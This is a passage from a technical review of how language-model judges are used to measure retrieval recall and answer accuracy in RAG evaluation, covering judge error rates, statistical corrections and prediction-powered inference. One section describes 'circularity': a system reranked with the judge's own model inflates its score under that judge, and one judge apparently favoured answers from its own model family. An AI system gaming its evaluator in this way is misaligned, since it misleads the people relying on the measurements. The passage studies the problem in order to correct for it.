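| nDCG, first 100 results | .94 | .77 |
| Classical recall, first 100 results | .93 | .83 |

At a τ of .89, rankings based on UMBRELA's labels and on human labels put about one pair of systems in 18 in opposite orders. On a single question, with a τ of .55, they disagree on more than one pair in five. The researchers conclude that UMBRELA's labels can replace human ones for comparing whole systems. Letting people filter or edit the model's labels didn't bring the rankings closer to those from fully manual labels.

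The labels differ much more than the rankings. UMBRELA gave a grade of 2 or 3, meaning at least part of an answer, to about 110 passages per question, 31% more than the assessors' 84 or so. Of the passages that UMBRELA graded 3, the assessors also gave 263 a 3 and gave 384 a 2. Some of the differences are matters of interpretation. For a question about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA accepted a page on batteries and light bulbs that the assessor rejected. Sometimes the assessor was probably wrong, as when one gave top marks to a page about Jews of Eastern European descent for a question about cancer rates on the east coast, presumably of the US. No second person labelled the same questions, so the study can't show how much two human assessors would have differed.

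A ranking can survive many wrong labels if the judge makes them at the same rates for every system. Suppose a sufficiency judge rejects 5% of the sufficient results and accepts 20% of the insufficient ones:

| Search | True recall | Sufficient results accepted | Insufficient results accepted | Judge's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 47.5% | 10% | 57.5% |
| B | 60% | 57% | 8% | 65% |
| C | 70% | 66.5% | 6% | 72.5% |

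The searches are in the correct order, so τ is 1, but every figure is too high. The error is largest for the weakest search, so the gap between A and C shrinks from 20 points to 15. The figures are good enough for choosing the best search, but they overstate by 7.5 points how often search A finds the answer.

The high τ for recall in the TREC test is also weaker evidence about answer recall than about classical recall, which TREC measures. In classical recall, a lenient judge adds passages to both the numerator and the denominator, and the two increases partly cancel. The denominator of answer recall doesn't change, so every extra false hit raises the figure.

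Model labels don't always agree well with human labels, even for classical recall. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), earlier work on Brazilian Portuguese collections found that the two kinds of labels produced similar system rankings on nDCG, but not on precision or recall at ten results.

### Judging with the model that did the searching

The ranking becomes unreliable when the judge's errors favour some systems over others. This is the main argument Clarke and Dietz (2024) make against Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They accept the high τ but consider it no stronger evidence than an earlier result. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already reported a τ of .86 with GPT-3.5, and it still warned against giving up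 human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz point out that weak systems inflate τ, because any judge can tell them from good ones. Among the best 20 systems in the 2024 track, τ fell to .51, so the judge and the human assessors ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Researchers usually need to compare the best systems, since a new method has to beat them. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that part of the drop may be noise, because only 27 questions had human labels and the best systems have similar scores. A different group of human assessors might also have reordered some of these systems.

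Their main objection is *circularity*, where a system is built with the same kind of model that evaluates it. A relevance judge and a reranker both score how well a passage fits a query, so anyone who knows the judge's prompt and model can use them to rank results and get a high score. Clarke's team tried a version of this in the track. They pooled the top 20 results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones, and submitted the resulting order. This submission ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human ones.

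Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar, by reranking all the submitted results with UMBRELA's own labels:

| | Original results | Reranked with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| τ with human labels, best 60 systems | about .85 | .63 |
| τ, best 20 systems | .51 | .44 |
| τ, best 5 systems | not given | −.40 |

Among the best five systems, seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order. Twelve systems scored above .95 out of 1 on nDCG under UMBRELA's labels but only .68 to .72 under the human ones. The simulation is an extreme case because it used the same labels for ranking and scoring. Reranking also improved the systems' scores under human labels, so the model was useful for searching even though its labels could no longer be used to measure the result.

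Circularity could change the order of the searches in the example above. Suppose search D has a true recall of 66% and uses a reranker built on the same model as the judge. Its wrong results are then the ones this model rates highly, so the judge accepts 35% of them instead of 20%. The judge estimates D's recall at 74.6%, above its estimate for search C, although C finds the answer more often.

Recall can also be overstated when a system searches until a judge accepts the results and the same judge then measures recall. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of insufficient results, independently each time, and the system may search up to three times per question. On 100 questions that no search can answer, it will stop with a wrong acceptance on about 27. If the same judge measures recall and gives the same verdicts, all 27 count as hits. A separate judge with the same error rate and independent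 mistakes would count about ten. Nobody has published this experiment for sufficiency judges, so it is unknown how much real judges' mistakes overlap.

Clarke and Dietz also argue from principle that only people can set the standard, because search exists to serve human needs. This argument is strong for the 2024 track's questions, which were broad and often subjective. It is weaker for factual questions, since whether a page gives Max Born's date of birth hardly depends on who is reading. But people are still needed to find out how often a judge gets such cases wrong.

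### Newer judges

Frontier models made smaller errors in 2026 tests, at least in relevance grading and answer grading. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge was two or more grades away from the human grade for at most 7.7% of passages in a 2022 TREC collection, compared with 17% for a classifier trained on 16 labelled examples.

Relevance is still difficult to judge for harder questions. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used long, multi-part questions and graded each passage by how many parts it covered. A group of newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, again ranked whole systems much as people did. But participants' best relevance labels reached a kappa of only .30 to .34 with the human labels.

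Answer graders now make few mistakes, but whether they err by being too lenient or too strict varies. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models on 600 answers to very hard questions, with the reference answer supplied. The models were 96.5% accurate on average. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because for 553 of the 600 answers, the label counted as correct was the one that at least 90% of the judges had given.

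Wrong acceptances made up 81% of the errors with a short prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. At an error rate of 3.5%, the short prompt inflates the measured share of correct answers by about 2.2 points and the long one by about 0.2, although the two prompts are nearly equally accurate. The direction of the errors varied even more between models. On the answers where the judges nearly all agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection, and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured its own family. Reducing the amount of reasoning changed neither the accuracy nor the direction of the errors.

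Three other tests compared frontier graders with people:

- *Legal research.* In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of the items and the majority of the experts passed 67.7%. The Claude and Gemini judges were stricter, with more than three wrong rejections for each wrong acceptance.
- *Arabic culture and language.* In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges were more generous than the human experts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored answers 6.1 points too high on average, and GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points too low.
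- *Little-known facts.* In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded four models and put them in the same order as three human annotators did. It disagreed with the annotators on 7% to 10% of the answers, but most of the disagreements cancelled out, and its scores were 1.4 points too high on average.

Claude judges were strict on legal answers and lenient on Arabic ones, so an error rate from one task is a poor guide to another. The evidence on whether graders favour their own family is also mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its own answers by 2.0 points and those of the other three models by 0.9 to 1.5 points. *Legal Research Bench* rules out such favouritism because each judge agreed least with the experts on models from its own provider, but this isn't conclusive, since favouritism would also lower agreement.

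The improvement is less clear for sufficiency judges. GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4% on Chen, Hua and Xiao's pairs of nearly identical cases, but nobody has tested a comparable older judge on them, so we have no direct measure of progress. Judging sufficiency is also harder than grading answers.

A recall figure is an average, so a judge whose wrong acceptances and wrong rejections balance out can give a better figure than a more accurate judge whose errors all go one way. *Legal Research Bench* uses GPT-5.4 as its judge because that model's errors were the most evenly balanced, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa with the experts (.726, versus .715 for GPT-5.4).

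## Correcting a recall estimate for judge errors

A tester who knows how often a judge errs in each direction can remove the average effect of those errors from the recall figure. The judge accepts a question's results in two situations. Either they are sufficient and the judge recognises it, or they are insufficient and the judge makes a mistake. The share of questions that it accepts is therefore

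observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the share of results that the judge would accept even if every result were insufficient. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the remainder, because an imperfect judge's estimate rises by less than the true recall does. In the example of searches A, B and C, the judge had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and it estimated search A's recall at 57.5%. The formula gives (0.575 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 50%, which is A's true recall.

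Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language models as judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They had GPT-4.1-mini decide which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and the correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six chatbots they tested. The formula is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because such a judge accepts sufficient and insufficient results at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about recall.

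### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and counts hits in two steps, as CRAG did. URL matching finds 600 hits, and the judge accepts 250 of the other 400, so the reported recall is 85%. Take the error rates that Joren and colleagues measured for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a sensitivity of .935 and a specificity of .925. The judge accepted 62.5% of the questions it saw, and the corrected share is

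(0.625 + 0.925 − 1) / (0.935 + 0.925 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.86 = 64%

That is 256 of the 400 questions, which brings the total to 856 hits and recall to about 86%. The correction is small because the judge's roughly 17 wrong rejections nearly cancel its 11 wrong acceptances.

Now suppose the judge wrongly accepts 31% of insufficient cases, as the most lenient small model did with unrelated documents in Kochergin and Konovalov's test. The specificity is .69, the corrected share is 0.315 / 0.625, or 50%, and recall comes to about 80%. The same reported 85% can therefore correspond to a corrected recall of 86% or 80%, depending on the judge's specificity, which most papers don't report.

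The formula applies only to the 400 questions that the judge decided. Applying it to the overall 85%, with the first pair of error rates, gives 90%, because that wrongly counts the 600 URL matches as judge verdicts. Any errors in the URL matches need a separate check.

The judge decided all of CRAG's graph questions. Correcting the reported 74% with the two pairs of error rates gives 77% and 69%. Both pairs come from other judges and other questions, so the true figure could lie outside that range.

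### Judging pages one at a time

False hits pile up with k when a single accepted page counts as a hit. If the judge wrongly accepts a share e of useless pages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false hit among k of them is

1 − (1 − e)^k

Take an error rate of only 2% per page, and a search whose true recall is 70% at every k because the pages after the fifth add nothing. If the judge never misses a real answer, the tester will measure:

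| Pages judged | Unanswerable questions with at least one false hit | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 73% |
| 10 | 18% | 75% |
| 20 | 33% | 80% |
| 50 | 64% | 89% |

Measured recall rises 16 points between five pages and 50, although the search found no more answers. A rising curve like CRAG's is therefore weak evidence that deeper results help unless the tester knows the judge's error rate. A real judge's mistakes probably cluster on certain questions, since a question that causes an error on one page may cause errors on several. Fewer questions would then get a false hit than the table shows.

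The error rates in the formula have to be rates per question. Here a specificity of 98% per page becomes 36% per question at k = 50. Correcting the 89% with the page-level rate leaves it at 89%, while the question-level rate brings it back to 70%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges that look for faults in customer-service-style transactions, had a similar mismatch. It measured sensitivity per type of fault but needed it per turn of the conversation, so it presents its corrected figures only as rough orders of magnitude.

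### Drawing the human-checked sample

To estimate the judge's error rates on their own data, testers need people to label a sample of the cases the judge decided. In the worked example, these are the 400 questions without a URL match. The other 600 are probably easier, so including them could make the judge seem more accurate than it was on those 400. The sample should also have the same k, text, mix of questions and prompt as the main test. People should label all the results for a question together, because the recall figure uses one verdict for the whole set.

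Human labellers should also work without seeing the judge's label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which biases people towards agreeing with it.

A good search produces few insufficient cases, so the specificity is often estimated from very few labels. In the example, a random 100 of all 1,000 questions would include about 14 insufficient cases, while a random 100 of the 400 would include about 36. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three such labels for one of its data sets, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero. A corrected share falls below zero whenever the judge accepts a smaller share of cases than its estimated rate of wrong acceptances, and it exceeds 100% whenever the judge accepts a larger share than its estimated sensitivity. An impossible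 value shows that the error rates are too uncertain or come from the wrong cases.

With a fixed budget, it pays to label more of whichever group contributes more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues start with about ten cases of each kind and then set the proportion by

insufficient cases / sufficient cases ≈ (1 / observed share − 1) × √(wrong acceptance rate / wrong rejection rate)

For the worked example with the first pair of error rates, this means about 78 insufficient and 122 sufficient cases out of 200. A tester can't know which cases are insufficient before labelling them, but can find more by drawing extra cases from those the judge rejected. The tester must then weight the labels to correct for the extra draws. Otherwise wrong rejections are overrepresented and the sensitivity estimate is too low.

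Using a judge's error rates from another test is risky because they change with the material. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026), model labels raised a ranking score by 51% on average on a set of financial questions and by almost nothing on a set about COVID-19. The labels also lowered classical recall on the financial set and more than doubled it on the COVID-19 set. Part of the difference comes from how many relevant documents the human assessors listed, so a judge's apparent errors also depend on the reference labels.

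A judge's error rates can also differ between two systems on the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to hard multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance, was .09 for Gemma's answers and .38 for Qwen's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

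A comparison of two searches can be biased in the same way if the judge's error rates differ between them, for example because one returns snippets and the other full pages, or because one uses the judge's own model as a reranker. Measuring the error rates separately for each search removes this bias but takes twice as many labels. In the biology test, the resulting interval was also too wide to tell which model was better.

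### Widening the interval

A corrected figure is uncertain because the test has a limited number of questions and because the error rates come from a limited number of labels. The variance of the corrected share includes both:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed share among n judged questions, t the corrected share, s the sensitivity measured on m₁ sufficient cases, and c the specificity measured on m₀ insufficient ones. The interval is the corrected share plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. A weak judge widens the interval because s + c − 1 is in the denominator. Halving that term doubles the width even if nothing else changes.

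In the worked example, the usual 95% interval around the raw 85% runs from 83% to 87%. With Joren and colleagues' error rates, measured on 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient cases, the interval around the corrected 86% runs from 82% to 89%. This interval includes the chance variation in how many questions URL matching settles, but not the possibility that the error rates are wrong for these questions. A more lenient judge would give a corrected estimate of 80%, which is outside the interval.

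When specificity is measured on few cases, the corrected estimate's standard error can be larger than the estimate itself. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected the result of an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected figure was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the test's specificity had been measured on only 32 people without HIV.

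The simple interval can also be unreliable in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's version performs poorly, and that the usual alternatives treat the error rates as known. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before computing the interval. In their simulations, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the uncorrected estimate almost never did, except where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

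### Prediction-powered inference

A second method skips sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from the people's average on the checked cases, and subtracts the difference from the judge's average on the large set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any kind of machine prediction, and Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, brought it to search evaluation. For recall it reads

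true share ≈ judge's share on the large set − (judge's share − people's share on the checked set)

The standard formulas treat the two sets as separate, so suppose the team runs more questions until the judge has decided another 100, and people check those. If the judge accepts 62 and the people accept 50, the judge's acceptance rate is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from 62.5% gives a corrected share of 50.5% for the original 400, and overall recall is about 80%.

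The 95% interval depends on how much the individual differences vary. The table compares three ways of using the same 100 labels, for an accurate judge (three wrong acceptances and four wrong rejections) and a lenient one (15 and three):

| Estimate of the sufficient share among the judged questions | Accurate judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 human labels alone | 64% ± 9 | 50% ± 10 |
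| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | 63% ± 8 | 51% ± 13 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 64% ± 7 | 51% ± 9 |

With the lenient judge, the sensitivity and specificity formula gives a wider interval than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the human labels alone, even with unlimited judged questions. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences met their condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

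Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference always has the smaller variance of the two methods in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, also weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are. If the judge is useless, the weight approaches zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states more generally that the interval remains valid when predictions are bad, although they don't improve it.

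That guarantee requires the checked cases to resemble the rest. Suppose the team reuses the 12-point adjustment on harder questions, of which only 20% have sufficient results. The lenient judge, with the same error rates as before, would accept about 43%, and subtracting 12 points would leave 31%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity would give the correct 20%, because it depends only on the judge's error rates, not on the share of sufficient cases. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when people can check a fresh random sample for each test. The older formula is useful when the labels come from an earlier test with an easier or harder mix, provided the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

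Search measures add a complication because people and judges often label single documents, while the measure applies to a whole query. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) extends the method to this case for precision. On a public set of shopping searches, 30 human-labelled queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points, and adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to about 3.5. More verdicts didn't reduce it further, and with 60,000 extra queries it was back at 4.45, so the small human sample seems to set the limit. For answer recall, a tester can avoid the complication by turning the page verdicts into one hit or miss per question and then comparing that with a person's verdict on the same question.

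### Modelling the whole system at once

*The RAT* puts the judge's errors into a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and narrows it as labels come in. It describes a question by whether retrieval succeeded, whether the reader declined to answer, and whether the answer was correct. The probability of each combination is

P(retrieval) × P(declining, given retrieval) × P(correct answer, given both)

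The model also includes the probability of each pair of judge verdicts, one on the retrieval and one on the answer, for every possible combination. Questions that people labelled only in part can then contribute, and every figure reflects the uncertainty about the judge.

On HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, accepted 77% of the successful retrievals and 17% to 19% of the failed ones. It estimated recall for three searches at 26% to 31%, but only 15% to 22% of retrievals had returned every listed document. Some of the acceptances counted as false may be correct, since an unlisted paragraph can also contain the answer.

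In *The RAT*, adding 5,000 questions labelled by the judge to 200 labelled by people barely helped. The reader should answer correctly after a successful retrieval and decline after a failed one. The interval for how often it did so shrank from 9.4 points to 8.0, and the average error hardly changed. *The RAT* doesn't give the corresponding result for recall, but it found that extra human labels on the retrieval helped more in judging the reader's behaviour than extra labels on the answers. Once we know whether retrieval succeeded, we only need to check the answer's correctness for questions where it did and the reader answered.

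### What a report of recall should state

Many reports give a single agreement rate for the judge, which doesn't show whether its errors raise or lower measured recall. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured evidence recall on questions about Chinese essayists, using a judge that agreed with people 91.2% of the time. For one system, recall rose from 67.2% with five results to 76.7% with 15. If the remaining 8.8% of verdicts were all wrong acceptances, true recall with 15 results would be about 68%, and if they were all wrong rejections, about 85%.

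*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a better example to follow. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two peer reviews made the same criticism, and it reports the judge's sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) along with both the raw and corrected results. With those error rates, a raw rate of 5% is corrected to about 2%, while a raw rate of 20% stays at 20%.

A reader can interpret a recall figure, and compare it with another, if the report states:

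- the query that went to the search engine, whether a person or a model wrote it, and the date if the search ran on the live web;
- k, and whether the judge saw snippets, full pages or the text in the reader's prompt, including any limit on length;
- each step that could produce a hit, with the number of hits it added (600 and 250 in the worked example);
- the judge's exact model and prompt, whether it read the pages together or separately, and whether it saw the reference answer;
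- its sensitivity and specificity per question, with the number of sufficient and insufficient cases behind them and how the testers chose those cases;
- the raw figure next to the corrected one, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates.

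## What retrieval recall says about the final answers

Accuracy depends on recall and on how well the reader does in two situations, when the retrieved material contains the needed facts and when it doesn't:

accuracy = recall × (accuracy with sufficient material) + (1 − recall) × (accuracy with insufficient material)

The formula is exact as long as every figure comes from the same questions and the same labels. Suppose a search finds the facts for 60 of 100 questions, and the reader answers 85% of those correctly and 45% of the other 40. That makes 51 + 18 = 69 correct answers, nine more than the 60 questions the search covered. Recall is a strict upper limit on accuracy only if the reader gets nothing right without the facts. Otherwise, accuracy exceeds recall whenever the reader's correct answers without the facts (18 here) outnumber its mistakes with them (9).

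Joren and colleagues measured both accuracies for several 2024 models on three question sets, which they split using their judge's labels. Each cell below gives the accuracy with sufficient text, the accuracy with insufficient text, and the overall accuracy calculated from the formula.

| Reader | FreshQA (77.4% sufficient) | HotpotQA (44% sufficient) | MuSiQue (44.6% sufficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
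| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 / 79 | 71.9 / 59.5 / 65 | 83.4 / 61.4 / 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 / 78 | 67.5 / 49.4 / 57 | 83.4 / 49.5 / 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 / 64 | 66.7 / 38.3 / 51 | 74.0 / 40.4 / 55 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 / 23 | 64.1 / 37.9 / 49 | 23.3 / 10.1 / 16 |

On the same MuSiQue texts, GPT-4o reaches 71% and Gemma 16%, so the recall figure of 44.6% predicts neither. Joren and colleagues put the accuracy of the three larger models with insufficient text at 35% to 62%. (Their table gives 33% to 61%.)

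### Right answers from insufficient text

They read such cases and sorted them into eight kinds. Chance explains three of them. A guess at a yes/no question is right about half the time, and the odds are similar when a question names its possible answers, such as whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members. If a question is ambiguous, the reader may happen to choose the interpretation that the test set uses. For example, one question asks for the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain* without specifying which one.

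In three other kinds, the text supplies part of the answer. The reader may infer a missing link, such as the one between *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* and Mickey Mouse, add a missing fact from its training, or complete a long chain of reasoning that the judge did not credit. For example, to count the cyclists who have won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year, a reader has to compare several lists of winners year by year. The last two kinds are questions the reader could answer without any text, and mistakes by the judge or the answer grader.

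Answer recall gives a search that returned partial evidence a score of zero, even though the search helped. A guess or a memorised answer is not evidence about the search. Joren and colleagues believe that training knowledge explains most of the correct answers, but they still found many after removing the questions a model could answer without retrieved text.

The judge's mistakes may explain more of the correct answers on insufficient text than the paper suggests. Suppose the text is sufficient for 70 of 100 questions, and the reader answers 85% of those correctly and 10% of the other 30. If the judge rejects all 30 but also wrongly rejects 20 of the 70, it labels 50 questions insufficient, and the reader gets 17 + 3 = 20 of them right. The reader then seems to answer 40% of the insufficient cases correctly, when the true figure is 10%. This may have happened with the MuSiQue cases.

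What a model learned in training also affects tests of search agents. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, researchers found that on established benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly use the web to confirm answers they already have. The models did much worse when a question went beyond what they knew. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measures what each model already knows by having it answer every question four times without tools. The benchmark's questions use facts from a 90-day window, although some of those facts may have leaked earlier and the models' training data end at different dates.

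### Wrong answers from sufficient text

The 115 cases that people labelled give a cleaner view, because the judge's mistakes play no part:

| Reader | Sufficient text: correct / declined / wrong | Insufficient text: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
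| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 4.8% / 17.5% | 7.7% / 73.1% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

When the text was insufficient, the readers answered correctly far less often here than on the three larger sets. These questions were chosen to depend on the text, which would lower the figure anyway, but the result also fits the suspicion about the judge's labels. Each percentage comes from only 52 or 63 cases.

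Even when the text was sufficient, the readers failed to give the right answer in 14% to 29% of cases. In some of these cases, the text contradicted the reference answer, so the reader may have been right. In others, the reader had all the facts but combined them wrongly or made an arithmetic mistake. For many errors, Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause.

Accuracy scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, although a wrong answer usually does more harm. A system could refuse whenever a judge finds the text insufficient, but it would lose the correct answers the reader gives anyway. Joren and colleagues combined the judge's label with the reader's confidence to decide when to answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 points in the best cases, but it did not help Gemma on MuSiQue.

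They also report that retrieval makes models refuse less often, with Claude's refusal rate falling from 84.1% to 52%. The size of that drop is doubtful, because Claude's accuracy on each of the three question sets is above the 48% that a 52% refusal rate would allow. *CRAG* also found that refusals fell with retrieval, in a test with 1,335 questions.

### CRAG's accuracy in 2024

The estimated recall of CRAG's web search was 85% at 50 pages, but the best of the simple systems answered only 43.6% of questions correctly. That system used GPT-4 Turbo, which had 33.5% right with no retrieval at all:

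| GPT-4 Turbo | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% |
| 50 web pages and graph data | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% |

Retrieval raised the share of correct answers by ten points and the share of wrong answers by almost 17. CRAG's scoring subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the system's score fell from 20.0 to 13.4 with retrieval. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 3.4 to 9.1 because its wrong answers increased by less than three points.

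If recall was 85%, the reader used the answer in at most 51% of the cases where retrieval had found it (43.6 / 85), even if all its correct answers came from those cases. But because of the prompt limit, web text containing the answer reached the model for at most about 55% of questions, and dividing by 55 instead gives 79%. The reader therefore looks poor or fairly good depending on whether the tester measures recall before or after applying the prompt limit. Neither percentage is exact, because the prompt also contained graph data, which probably supplied some answers missing from the web text.

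Retrieval raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by seven points on moderately popular entities and six on obscure ones, where its own knowledge was weaker, but lowered it by four on popular ones. Commercial systems with their own search engines did much better in 2024. Human graders found 74% of Copilot Pro's answers perfect or acceptable and 18% wrong.

### A test in which the reader knew nothing

Recall predicts accuracy much better when the reader can't know the answers. Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, tested this with a simulated memory. Each episode presents ten made-up facts in one fixed form ("The slot is value"). The agent keeps up to five of them, and when a question arrives, it passes three to the reader, FLAN-T5-large, an old and small model. Huang scored 300 questions under several conditions:

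| What the reader received | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy when the fact was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | – |
| The three most recent facts kept | 30.7% | 23.3% | 70.7% |
| The three kept facts most like the question | 47.3% | 36.3% | 73.2% |
| All ten facts | 100% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Only the needed fact | 100% | 74.7% | 74.7% |

Accuracy is roughly recall times 0.73, because the second half of the formula is close to zero. In the third row, 142 questions had the fact, and the reader answered 104 of them correctly. It answered 109 correctly in total, so it got five of the other 158 right, presumably by guessing. Huang attributes five in six failures to memory, but this counts those five right answers as failures. Without them, the share is four in five.

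### Assigning errors to the search or the reader

Live news is close to this situation, since no model has learned today's events in training. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a study by researchers mostly from Stanford University and the company Together AI, tested six commercial chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in six languages. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly, and three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause:

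| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was badly formatted | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| The model misread the correct source | 3.3% |
| Other (wrong entity, wrong date, missed qualifier) | 7.8% |

The first two rows make up 71.5% of the errors, which is not an estimate of how often the search failed. These 1,071 errors are 8.5% of all 12,600 answers, but some failed searches must have ended in a right answer. If half of them did, the search failed for about 17% of the answers. Half is plausible because the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the English questions correctly with search switched off, compared with 89% to 97% with search. Having five options to choose from helped, as accuracy on one day's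 questions fell from 86.9% to about 71% without them.

The two kinds of error are also hard to tell apart. All three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors, and the chatbot writes the search queries and chooses among the sources. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while the English sources that a chatbot found gave 10% to 12%. A judge may or may not count this as a failed search, depending on whether it is given the reference answer.

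Suzgun and colleagues found few reading errors, but Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found that most errors occurred after retrieval. They had Qwen 3.5, an open model with nine billion parameters, check 293 claims against small collections of passages that annotators had selected. One search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, 56 of them with the complete evidence in the prompt.

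Not all of these were reading errors. In its written reasoning, the model correctly rejected the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A program that checks verdicts against the cited passages detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. On the set of real-world claims, such checks reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

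They then ran the same claims against all of Wikipedia, about 20.8 million passages:

| Wikipedia claims | Small collection | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER: complete evidence in the prompt | 65 of 66 | 54 of 66 |
| FEVER: correct verdicts on those 66 claims | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER 2.0: complete evidence in the prompt | 62 of 62 | 55 of 62 |
| FEVER 2.0: correct verdicts on those 62 claims | 44 | 45 |
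| Both: correct verdicts on claims with no evidence either way | 49 of 65 | 14 of 65 |

Recall fell by 17 points on FEVER and 11 on FEVER 2.0, but accuracy on the claims with evidence hardly changed. On FEVER, the system correctly judged more claims than it had complete evidence for. Nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from claims that should have received "not enough information". The larger collection contained passages on the same subjects as these claims, and the model now gave a definite verdict. Recall can't measure this failure because these claims have no evidence to find.

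### Which measures follow answer quality

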